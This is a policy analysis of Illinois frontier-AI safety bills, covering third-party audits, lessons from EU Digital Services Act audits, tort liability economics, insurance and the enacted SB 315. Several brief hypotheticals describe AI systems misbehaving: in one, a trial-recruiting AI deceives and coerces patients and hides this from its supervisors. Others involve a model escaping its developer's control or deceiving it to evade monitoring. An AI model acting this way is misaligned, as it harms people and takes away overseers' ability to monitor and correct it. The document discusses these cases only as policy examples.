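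Employees may also perform better when they expect an audit, according to research from other fields cited by Homewood and colleagues. They note that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management, but can also keep quiet because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on a release. Their paper analyzes how such reviews might work and does not measure what happened at any AI company.

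### The objection that there are no standards

Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet told a Senate committee on May 20 that Illinois would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, Capitol News Illinois reported. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, another trade group, told WIRED that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors" under a regime that was "all liability and no standards".

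The trade group NetChoice made the longest version of this argument in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026). It argued that the bill required audits under "generally accepted auditing standards" even though nobody had written such standards for frontier AI safety. It added that auditors could not apply the bill's undefined "unreasonable" risk standard, so the audit would become "theater".

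This argument is less persuasive against SB 3261, which would have required the auditor to check the company against its own plan and public statements rather than judge whether a risk was unreasonable. For example, an auditor could determine whether the company tested model C before releasing it by comparing two dates. SB 3261 also did not mention generally accepted auditing standards, so no company could have broken the law by failing to find any. But this meant the bill set no standard for the quality of the audit.

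The objection is stronger when the plan itself is vague. Homewood and colleagues quote a line from Anthropic's policy, that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. No auditor could find a breach, because the company complies whether or not it asks anyone. They recommend replacing such lines with commitments that state what will trigger the outside advice. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights supported the Illinois audits and rejected the trade groups' case as weak, but agreed that nobody can meaningfully audit commitments this vague. SB 3261 would at least have required the auditor to identify any commitments too unclear to check.

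### Who could have done the work

Sen. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, said on May 13 that he saw nothing in SB 315 to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor, Schweikert reported. SB 3261 would have required an auditor to have a good reputation and two kinds of expert, but it would not have barred one who owned shares in the company being audited or had helped write its safety plan.

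Other critics doubted that enough qualified auditors existed. The Consumer Technology Association warned in its *Letter to Senator Edly-Allen on SB 315* (2026) that companies might break the law only because they could not find an auditor. Rep. Daniel Didech pointed to boutique firms and large accounting firms as possible auditors. Wisor named the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organizations that includes METR.

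Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm that might review a company's compliance. The ratings are their own judgments:

| Possible reviewer | Expertise in AI | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation groups | High | Low | Medium |
| Specialist AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
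| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

No kind of firm is strong in both AI and compliance. The obvious solution is a team, such as an accounting firm that hires an evaluation group as a subcontractor. SB 3261 would have pushed companies toward such teams by requiring both kinds of expertise and expressly letting the auditor contract for them.

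Staffing is a tighter limit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, many of them for governments. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, had about 15 to 20. Still, Section 35 would have covered few companies. If ten developers each needed eight auditors for three months, the audits would take 20 person-years of work a year, which looks feasible if accounting firms supply much of the staff.

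The required depth of the audit also matters. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, to the highest, where they can rule out significant deception. The researchers place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. They think outside groups could probably cover the industry broadly at the lower levels but could not immediately meet demand for the highest. An auditor working at the lowest level would probably notice that the log for model C was missing, but might not notice that someone had backdated it. Some of the researchers work for METR and other groups that could be hired as auditors, so they may have an interest in a larger market, though their estimate of how much auditing such groups could do is cautious.

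The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026) asked Gov. JB Pritzker to veto the bill and recommended first following Virginia, which told a state department to study whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license outside verifiers. Such a study makes sense if auditors must certify that a model is safe, since experts disagree about how to measure safety. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised requires less study beforehand.

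NYU Stern replied that the law would create demand for auditors and that developers had until 2028 to prepare. SB 3261 would have given them a year less, and it had no exception for a company that searched for a qualified auditor and failed to find one. Brundage and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice has such an exception, because signatories must get outside evaluations only as far as they can find qualified evaluators. A similar clause would have addressed much of the trade groups' objection, although companies might then have been tempted to search less thoroughly.

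### What happened when Europe required audits

Frontier AI audits have almost no track record, but social media audits do. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. As in SB 3261, the company hires and pays the auditor. The European rules are stricter in other ways. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes bans on conflicts of interest and limits on how long an auditor can work for the same platform. A platform that receives a negative finding must also take corrective steps and report on them, according to *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025), and the public can read versions of the reports.

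The auditors did find violations. In the first round, in 2024, 18 of the 19 reports, all but Wikipedia's, contained at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second round, 19 of the 21 companies that had published reports received a negative opinion. A single failure is enough for a negative opinion, so the totals look harsher than the detailed results. Auditors in the first round judged that companies complied, on average, with more than 85% of the law's requirements, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*.

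Auditors reached clear findings where duties were specific. The rule platforms failed most often requires them to promptly notify people of decisions on their complaints about content and tell them how to appeal. Auditors gave negative opinions on it in 43% of reports, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark*. KPMG carries out such audits, so it has an interest in showing that they find problems, but others can easily check a count of published opinions. Zornetta's study of the first 19 reports also found significant discrepancies in how platforms carried out their transparency duties. It concluded that mandatory disclosure is unreliable unless somebody verifies it, which supports Wisor's argument about homework.

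The audits were much weaker on the law's broadest duty, to assess and reduce risks to society such as harm to elections or public health. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had matched each risk with a response. They seldom checked whether the response worked. Only X, formerly Twitter, received a negative opinion on these duties. For four other platforms, the auditors declined to give an opinion because the European Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also criticizes auditors' apparent reluctance to interpret the law.

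Auditors had similar trouble with technical questions. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages in all, tested rules on recommendation systems, advertising to minors and the use of sensitive data in advertising. YouTube's auditor wrote that it had confirmed "with reasonable accuracy" that the platform told minors from adults, but gave no method or error rate. Meta's auditor accepted the age that users had entered. TikTok's auditor admitted that it lacked the evidence to judge whether changing a setting had properly altered recommendations throughout the period. It gave TikTok a negative conclusion, so the auditor that was frank about its limits produced the worse result for its client. Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential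 ones may describe better tests.

SB 3261's audit was more like the European checks that worked than the ones that didn't. A promise to run 400 prompts before release is closer to a rule about notifying users than to a general duty to protect elections. The comparison also suggests that if a company had promised to "assess" or "mitigate" a risk without giving any detail, auditors would probably have confirmed that it had a process and checked nothing more.

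### When the company picks and pays the auditor

X's case shows that a company can replace an auditor that criticizes it. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, criticized gaps in its risk assessment and noted that X had claimed to have a separate assessment of data risks but did not produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's open investigation. For the second audit it hired BDO, which gave no opinion on the matters under investigation. Albert acknowledges that changing auditors is legal and that some audit rules require it to protect independence. But the timing suggests that X wanted a less critical auditor, and the European conflict-of-interest rules did not prevent the change.

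A company could have done the same under SB 3261, which had no conflict-of-interest rule beyond the words "reputable" and "third-party". But the company would have had to keep each report for five years, so the attorney general could still have read the dropped auditor's report.

Commercial pressure on auditors is usually subtler than the threat of dismissal. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors want to keep large clients, that small auditors may feel this most, and that a firm selling the same company other services has another reason to be lenient. If an evaluation group with a $10 million budget earns $2 million from auditing one developer, losing that client would cost it a fifth of its income. Losing the audit fee would barely affect a Big Four firm, but the firm might hope to sell the developer tax advice or consulting. Evaluation groups also depend on developers for access to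 future models, and Brundage and colleagues think this may discourage them from publishing unwelcome findings.

Auditors also have a reputational reason to be strict, since companies usually want an auditor whom others trust, and a firm known for lax audits would lose its value to them. SB 3261 would have weakened this incentive by letting companies keep the reports private. If a firm had passed a company that skipped half its tests, the attorney general might have been the only one to find out.

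To reduce the conflict, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, and that a separate body oversee auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. They also discuss having insurers or a regulator-run fund pay for audits. An insurer that will have to cover a disaster wants an accurate account of the risk, while a developer may want a favorable report. They don't recommend a particular payment system because there is little evidence on which works best. SB 3261 included none of these protections. SB 315 later added limits on auditors' conflicts of interest and required companies to publish a redacted version of the report, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

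## Whether the threat of lawsuits makes AI developers more careful

SB 3444's opponents believed that the threat of lawsuits makes AI developers more careful. If they were right, the bill's liability shield would have made disasters more likely, besides leaving victims without compensation. If lawsuits hardly affect what developers do, the shield would have harmed the public less and might have been worth granting in exchange for a published safety protocol.

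Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, produced the standard analysis of this question long before modern AI. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits after an accident with safety rules before it. The better choice depends on four factors:

- whether companies or the government know more about the risk;
- whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do;
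- whether it might escape a lawsuit; and
- what each system costs to run.

Shavell concluded that lawsuits should be the main way to control the risk of ordinary accidents, and that the government should directly restrict activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. An AI catastrophe is more like a chemical plant explosion than a fall on an icy step, but the four factors do not all favor regulation.

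### Who knows the risks

Developers usually know more than any official about what their models can do. A developer that expects to be held liable for harm has a reason to use that knowledge to find the cheapest way to prevent it. A regulator that cannot tell how risky each company is has to give them all the same rule. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the best uniform rule suits a company of average risk, so it is too strict for safer companies and too lax for more dangerous ones. SB 3261 partly avoided this problem by letting each developer write its own safety plan.

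The government sometimes knows more about a risk than developers do. An intelligence agency may have learned that a terrorist group is trying to culture a particular pathogen, and a developer unaware of this will underestimate the danger of an AI model that could help the group. Shavell extended the economic model to cover this case and found that companies that underestimate a risk take even less care, since the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter a company from running a risk it does not see.

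### A $50 billion company and a $500 billion disaster

Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. In Shavell's model, a company decides how much to spend on care, *x*, by minimizing

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident when the company spends *x*, and it falls as *x* rises. The chance that victims sue is *q*, the harm is *h*, and the company's assets are *y*. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, since a company cannot lose more than it has. The public would want the company to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The two sums match only if victims are certain to sue and the company can pay in full.

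Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of carelessly causing a disaster that does $500 billion in harm.

| | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Expected harm to the public | $500 million |
| Developer's expected liability without a shield | At most $50 million |
| Developer's expected liability with SB 3444's shield | Near zero |
| Maximum penalty for one violation of SB 3261 | $1 million |

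The third figure is not exactly zero, because a jury might find that the developer was reckless. The attorney general could seek the penalty even if no disaster had occurred, which is not true of the other amounts.

Suppose that a precaution costs $20 million a year and would cut the chance of disaster in half. The public would avoid $250 million in expected harm, far more than the precaution costs. Without a shield, the developer would have a reason to pay for it, because it would save up to $25 million in expected liability. With the shield, the developer would save almost nothing. A $1 million penalty would not change that decision, even if the developer had promised the precaution in its safety plan and was certain to get caught. Breaking the promise would cost more than keeping it only if the attorney general proved more than 20 violations a year.

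If the precaution cost $100 million, the public would still benefit by far more than that, but none of these rules would give the developer a financial reason to buy it. This developer's assets are a tenth of the possible harm, so lawsuits make it take account of at most a tenth of the danger.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that insolvency limits the liability of rich companies only in large catastrophes. This developer could pay in full for a $5 billion disaster, but not for a $500 billion one. SB 3444's shield would have begun at $1 billion in property damage or 100 victims, so it would have removed liability for disasters between $1 billion and $50 billion, where the threat of a lawsuit gives this developer the right incentive. A defender of the shield could argue that it takes little from victims, because a company that cannot pay for a catastrophe is largely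 immune already. That is a fair point only about disasters too large for the developer to pay for.

### Whether victims would sue and win

In Shavell's model, a company may escape a lawsuit because victims cannot trace the harm to its source or because the harm is spread so thinly that nobody finds it worthwhile to sue. The victims of a biological attack would find it worthwhile to sue, but tracing the attack to an AI model could be difficult because investigators would need the attacker's conversations with it. If the developer had published the model's weights, the attacker could have run the model on a private computer and destroyed the records.

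The victims would then have to prove causation. If they have a 40% chance of suing and winning, the developer's expected liability in the example falls from $50 million to $20 million. The $20 million precaution would then save the developer only $10 million, so it would no longer be worth its cost, though it would be if insolvency were the only limit on liability.

In theory, courts could correct for this by raising damages. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that if an injurer has a 40% chance of having to pay, damages of two and a half times the harm would restore the right incentive. But this does not work for a company that cannot pay for the harm even once.

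SB 3261 avoided the problem of causation because the attorney general would have had to prove only that a developer broke a rule, such as the duty to follow its own plan, and not that the violation caused an injury.

### What each system costs

Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. According to Shavell, several estimates suggest that legal and other administrative costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Ordinary insurance would compensate victims more cheaply, so the case for liability depends heavily on whether it prevents accidents.

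Lawsuits have the advantage of costing little until somebody gets hurt, while regulation costs money every year. If ten developers each paid $2 million for a yearly audit, they would spend $20 million even in a year when nothing went wrong. That is small next to the $500 million in expected harm from the single developer in the example, so cost is probably the least important of the four factors here.

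### Why lawsuits and audits work better together

In Shavell's model, using both systems is usually best. The government sets a minimum standard of care, and liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it. The standard can then be lower than it would need to be without lawsuits, which spares the safer companies some needless expense.

The exception is when companies have very few assets relative to the harm, or victims are very unlikely to sue. Liability then adds nothing to the best available standard. This might apply to an AI developer that could cause $500 billion in harm, but only if a regulator has set the best standard it can. SB 3261's audit would only have checked whether a developer followed a plan it had written itself, and the bill's rule against "unreasonable" catastrophic risk was hard to apply in advance.

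Under that bill, the developer in the earlier examples, which promised to test its model only in English, could have passed its audit, but liability would still have given it a reason to test in other languages. An audit could have revealed, before anyone got hurt, that a developer had skipped a promised test, and the auditor's findings might later have helped victims prove negligence. Only SB 3261 would have combined liability with audits, so that each covered some of the other's gaps.

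### The case for keeping liability

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project argued for keeping liability by pointing to existing common law. Negligence law needs no new agency or list of required tests, and it can apply to a danger that no legislator thought of. This is a good argument against a liability shield even if lawsuits are a weak deterrent, because Illinois had no other rule for these disasters in April 2026.

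Gabriel Weil wanted much more liability than existing law provides. He told Munis that SB 3444 went in "the opposite direction that we should be moving in".

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes catastrophic risk as a negative externality, a cost that a company imposes on other people without paying for it. Governments can tax carbon emissions because they can measure each ton, but nobody can measure how much one decision by an AI company adds to the chance of a catastrophe. If an AI system does cause harm, though, tracing that harm to the developer is probably easier than tracing a flood to a particular power plant's emissions. Weil therefore prefers to make the developer pay after the harm.

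The essay was a reply to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until the government regulates frontier AI. Weil would instead rely mainly on liability and use regulation to fill the gaps. He proposes strict liability, insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for near misses.

Weil prefers strict liability partly because negligence law requires developers to adopt only well-established safety practices, which gives them little reason to invent better ones. This matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. Shavell points out that a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so negligence law does not discourage it from carrying on a dangerous activity too often. For example, a developer might test every model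 properly and still release too many.

Weil proposes punitive damages to address the problem of insolvency. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He would therefore make developers pay for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

Weil's example is an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial. It deceives and coerces them, and hides this from the people and the other AI system supervising it. The drug injures 100 patients, causing each $100,000 in harm. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 patients, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

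The idea is clever, but current law would make it very hard to carry out. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and that courts are reluctant to award a high multiple of the actual harm. In the example, the multiple is 200. The award also depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to estimate well. If the jury put it at 0.02%, each patient would get $2 million. Weil rightly replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed. But a regulator can often correct a bad estimate more easily than a court can undo a final judgment.

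The scheme also depends on near misses. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe itself, no jury could have made the developer pay damages for the risk in an earlier case. Weil considers this a real limit but sees no strong reason to expect a catastrophe without earlier serious failures.

Weil has continued to advocate this program. He was due to present it at Harvard Law School in February 2026, two months before the Illinois hearing, according to the notice for the event, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his main article, he called his recommendations "much more controversial" than his description of existing law. The recommendations support rejecting SB 3444, but also imply that Illinois could not rely on its existing law to prevent a catastrophe.

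### Delay and excessive caution

Lawsuits are slow. A court might take five years to decide whether a developer should have tested its model in other languages, and by then the developer would have replaced the model several times. Weil agrees that judges may develop the law too slowly, and wants legislatures to set the rules in advance. He argues that companies respond to the liability they expect, so a clear statute could influence them before any case reached a verdict. This answers the objection about delay for a new liability law, but less fully for the common law of negligence, whose application to frontier AI is still uncertain.

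Uncertainty can also make companies too cautious. As Shavell notes, if courts make mistakes about what counts as reasonable care, companies may take excessive care to avoid being wrongly found negligent. A useful product might then come out late or not at all. Suppose a medical model would do $300 million worth of good and $40 million in expected harm, but would earn its developer only $30 million. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would withhold the model, and the public would lose far more in benefits than it avoided in harm.

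Weil answers that the government should subsidize the benefits directly rather than let developers impose risks on other people as a hidden subsidy. A well-aimed subsidy would solve the problem in the example, but a legislature may find it hard to identify such models and pay the right amount.

A law could also reduce uncertainty without granting immunity. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a full shield from tort claims over users' misuse of a model, but also discusses a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that a qualifying developer was not liable unless victims proved otherwise. If this cut the victims' chance of winning from 40% to 15%, the $50 billion developer's expected liability would fall from $20 million to $7.5 million, instead of to almost nothing.

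Even the full shield in that proposal is narrower than SB 3444's in one respect, because it would leave a developer liable for harm from its own use of its models. SB 3444 would have protected a qualifying developer even if a model it was running internally escaped control and committed a crime that killed 100 people, with no outside user to blame.

### Nuclear accidents and the Price-Anderson Act

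The United States already limits liability for nuclear accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the damages that nuclear power companies owe, but requires them to buy insurance to cover that amount. As Weil describes it, the public in effect bears the risk of any harm above the cap. Nuclear companies must also follow detailed federal safety rules.

SB 3444 had no insurance requirement or compensation fund. Suppose a law modeled on Price-Anderson capped an AI developer's liability at $10 billion and made it buy that much insurance. The victims of a $5 billion disaster could recover all their losses, and the victims of a $500 billion disaster could recover 2% of theirs. Under SB 3444, neither group would have recovered anything from a developer that qualified for the shield.

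Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest the nuclear law as a possible model for AI, but Weil rejects it. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while no set of rules could yet make very capable AI safe, so developers need to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. He also blames nuclear safety rules, which became stricter after 1974, for almost entirely stifling the industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) views nuclear regulation more favorably, as an example of how rules on a company's internal governance can control rare but catastrophic risks. On either view, SB 3444 would have adopted the part of nuclear policy that helps companies without the parts that protect the public.

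Compulsory insurance could also make a developer more careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that premiums turn a remote loss into a regular cost, and that a mandate is necessary because a company has no reason to insure against damages it could never pay. If the developer in the example had to carry $100 billion in coverage, an insurer that judged the risk correctly would charge at least $100 million a year. Halving the risk would save the developer about $50 million a year in premiums, twice what it would save in expected liability without insurance.

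This works only if the insurer can tell how careful the developer is, which is another use for an outside audit. It also requires insurers with enough money to pay a $100 billion claim. Under Weil's proposal, a developer that could neither find a policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself would not be allowed to deploy the model. That rule would be close to licensing, with the insurer deciding whether the developer can deploy.

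### Lawsuits against AI companies in 2026

Courts have had little chance to show how they would treat an AI catastrophe, because most suits so far concern harm to individuals. The parties in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* settled, so no jury decided what a careful chatbot company should have done.

State attorneys general also sued OpenAI in 2026. Suits by public officials bear on Shavell's third factor, because a state can sue even when the injured people lack the money or will to. Such suits do not necessarily make causation easier to prove.

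SB 3444 would not have shielded developers from liability for harms below its thresholds, such as a fraud that cost customers $200 million or a faulty medical model that killed 30 patients. For those harms, developers would have kept whatever incentive existing law gives them to be careful.

SB 3444 left this boundary unclear, though. SB 3261 counted only victims of "a single incident", but SB 3444 had no such limit. If one model had encouraged 100 people to kill themselves in separate conversations, its developer could have argued that the deaths together amounted to a critical harm. The families would have replied that the users' part in the conversations was "meaningful human intervention", which would have excluded the deaths from the definition.

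### Evidence that liability changes what developers do

Shavell's model describes how a company would behave if it weighed costs and risks rationally. There is much less evidence about how AI companies actually behave. Some have changed their products after being sued. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls for ChatGPT the next month. Character.AI, the chatbot service in the *Garcia* case, stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, about a year after that suit began.

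The timing fits the idea that lawsuits make companies more careful, but both companies were also under pressure from journalists, legislators and regulators, so it is hard to tell how much the suits contributed. The changes also came after deaths that the public knew about. They provide little evidence about whether a company would spend $20 million to prevent an unprecedented disaster that it thinks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening.

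Companies can also respond to liability by shifting the risk to other companies. In 1990, as Congress prepared to sharply increase liability for oil spills, Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would carry less oil to the United States in ships they owned or managed. This protected their assets but did not make tankers less likely to run aground. An AI developer might license a risky model to a small company with few assets and let that company deal with the public. Victims could still try to sue the developer for its own carelessness, but the arrangement would make it harder for them to get compensation.

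## What Illinois passed instead: SB 315

SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, report serious incidents and pay for a yearly outside audit. It contains no liability shield. It also leaves out two large parts of the bill Anthropic had backed: the rules on chatbots and children, and the ban on using or releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

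### Why SB 3444 had poor prospects

SB 3444 and SB 3261 both went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, the last action on either bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Assignments* list. That step does not formally kill a bill. SB 315 went back to Assignments under the same rule in April 2025, and the Senate revived it 13 months later. SB 3444 or SB 3261 could also return before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027, but senators have little reason to revive them now that SB 315 is law.

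SB 3444 was in trouble well before the deadline. The Illinois General Assembly lists Bill Cunningham as the bill's only Senate sponsor in the three and a half months it was pending. SB 3261 had gained 11 co-sponsors by mid-April, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026).

Gov. JB Pritzker was another obstacle. His office objected to giving AI companies a full shield from liability, and overriding a veto would have required three-fifths of each chamber. Pritzker made a similar argument when he signed SB 315. He said the alternative to regulation was to let "a handful of actors" avoid accountability and push the costs onto ordinary people, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

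The Secure AI Project, which wanted to keep developers' existing liability, also cited polling that showed opposition to the shield. An advocacy group's poll is weaker evidence than the lack of co-sponsors, because the result can depend heavily on how the question describes the shield. By mid-May OpenAI had disowned the shield too, and no large AI company was publicly defending it.

### How SB 315 became the vehicle

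SB 315 began as a shell bill, a placeholder that legislative leaders file so they can insert real text later. Senate President Don Harmon filed it in January 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH". The Executive Committee approved the placeholder 11–0 that March, and it had its second reading the next day, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). In May 2026 senators could therefore put new text into a bill that was already close to a final vote, while SB 3261 was still in a subcommittee.

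Sen. Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment to SB 315 on May 11 and became the bill's chief sponsor the next day. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaced everything after the enacting clause with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

That name came from another of Edly-Allen's bills, SB 3312, filed on the same day as SB 3261. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) page, the bill would have required safety frameworks and made developers report incidents to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It would also have set up a group to develop a public cloud computing resource called ILCompute. Its official synopsis doesn't mention audits or children.

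SB 315 combined the two bills. It took its name and the emergency agency's role from SB 3312, and it has the yearly audit and the definition of catastrophic risk found in SB 3261. The final act drops ILCompute. Supporters who called SB 3261 the earlier form of SB 315 were therefore only partly right.

Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, the emergency agency and Senate Republicans all asked for changes. Edly-Allen filed three more amendments between May 19 and May 21, the first of which again replaced the whole text. The act's final wording suggests that some critics got changes they wanted. NetChoice, a trade group, had attacked the bill for using an undefined standard of "unreasonable" risk, and the act has no such standard. Sen. John Curran, the Republican leader, had complained that his next-door neighbor could be an auditor. The act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", and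 Curran became a co-sponsor after the Senate vote.

The bill then passed quickly:

- On May 13 and May 20, the Senate Executive Committee backed the first two amendments, 13–0 each time.
- On May 21, the Senate passed the bill 52–5, a day before the deadline that stopped the April bills.
- On May 27, the House passed it 110–0 without changing the text.
- On July 6, Pritzker signed it in Chicago.

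Dougherty reported that all five senators who voted no were Republicans. Cunningham, who had sponsored SB 3444, became a sponsor of SB 315 on the day the House passed it.

Anthropic has said it was the first AI lab to support SB 315, but the public record does not show whether it was. OpenAI announced its support on May 13, the day the Executive Committee first took up the new text, and Anthropic's lobbyist endorsed the bill before the same committee. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported only that both companies endorsed the bill before it passed. Anthropic may have offered its support earlier, in the private negotiations. It has a stronger claim to have supported audits first, since it was supporting SB 3261 in April while OpenAI was still supporting SB 3444.

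### SB 3261 and SB 315 compared

The table compares SB 3261 as Edly-Allen filed it with the text of SB 315 that the Illinois General Assembly sent to the governor.

| | SB 3261 | SB 315 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Frontier developers, with most duties for those with at least $500 million in revenue; large chatbot providers | Frontier developers, with most duties for those with more than $500 million in revenue |
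| Child protection | Safety plans and incident reports from large chatbot providers | None |
| Ban on dangerous models | No use or release of a model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Attorney general | Emergency agency and attorney general |
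| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Outside audit | Yearly, from 2027 | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Auditor's independence | "Reputable" third party | No financial interest in the developer, or the reverse; pay cannot depend on the result |
| Audit report | Private, but the attorney general could read all of it | Developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days |
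| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million each |
| Lawsuits by victims | No new right to sue; no clause on existing claims | Expressly no new right to sue; existing claims expressly preserved |
| Start date | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

In press coverage of the act, Dougherty wrote that it would take effect in 2028, but only its main duties begin then. Dougherty also gave the threshold for a catastrophe as $1 million in property damage, when the act sets it at more than $1 billion.

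### What SB 3261 would have done that SB 315 does not

The biggest loss in SB 315 is SB 3261's ban on dangerous models. SB 315 requires a large developer to describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk and then to do what it described, but it doesn't require those measures to be adequate. The company in the earlier example, which promised to test its model for help with biological weapons only in English, would comply with SB 315 by running those tests. Under SB 3261, the attorney general could have argued before any attack that the plan was inadequate and the release unlawful.

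SB 315 also omits the chatbot rules in SB 3261 that were meant to protect children. Those rules had a serious drafting flaw that might have let many chatbot companies avoid them, but the flaw could have been fixed.

SB 3261 would also have let the attorney general update the definition of a frontier model every year, while SB 315 fixes the threshold at 10^26 operations. From 2029 the emergency agency must report to the legislature each year and may recommend changes, but only legislators can make them. If developers find ways to build dangerous models with fewer operations, the act will not cover those models until the legislature amends it.

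SB 315 keeps one gap from SB 3261. Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the bill's main penalty section applies only to large developers.

### Faster reports of fewer incidents

SB 315's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than SB 3261's 15 days. The 72 hours start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. But SB 315 also narrowed the list of incidents. Dougherty described the duty as covering incidents that could cause harm, but for several types of incident, the harm must already have happened.

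In the earlier example of stolen weights, a company discovers the theft on March 1 and learns on March 5 that the thieves plan a nerve gas attack. SB 3261 would have required the company to report the theft within 15 days, and was meant to require a warning within a day of learning about the planned attack.

Read literally, SB 315 does not count the theft as a critical safety incident until it "results in death or bodily injury", so the company does not have to report it on March 1. The 24-hour rule does not require a report on March 5 either, because it applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, and none has occurred by then.

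SB 3261 was better at giving officials a chance to act, which is the purpose of a reporting law. But almost any company would call the police anyway, and one that stayed silent might face negligence suits.

The act treats loss of control the same way. If a model escapes its developer's control but does no physical harm, the developer need not report the escape, even if it reveals a much higher risk of catastrophe. SB 3261 would have required a report. Both texts do cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

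### A more independent audit

SB 315 improved the audit by adding rules that SB 3261 lacked. A developer may not hire an auditor if either company has a financial interest in the other, and may not make the fee depend on the findings. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must disclose the auditor's methods, the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have.

The act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer clearly counts. It is less clear whether an accounting firm could audit a developer that also pays it $10 million a year for tax advice. The act expressly allows a developer to pay for the audit, so ordinary fees may not count as an interest. Nothing stops a developer from replacing a critical auditor either, as X did in Europe.

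Publication may do more to keep auditors honest, because SB 315 lets journalists, rivals and researchers read the redacted report and compare it with what the company did. Only the attorney general could have discovered under SB 3261 that an auditor had passed a careless company.

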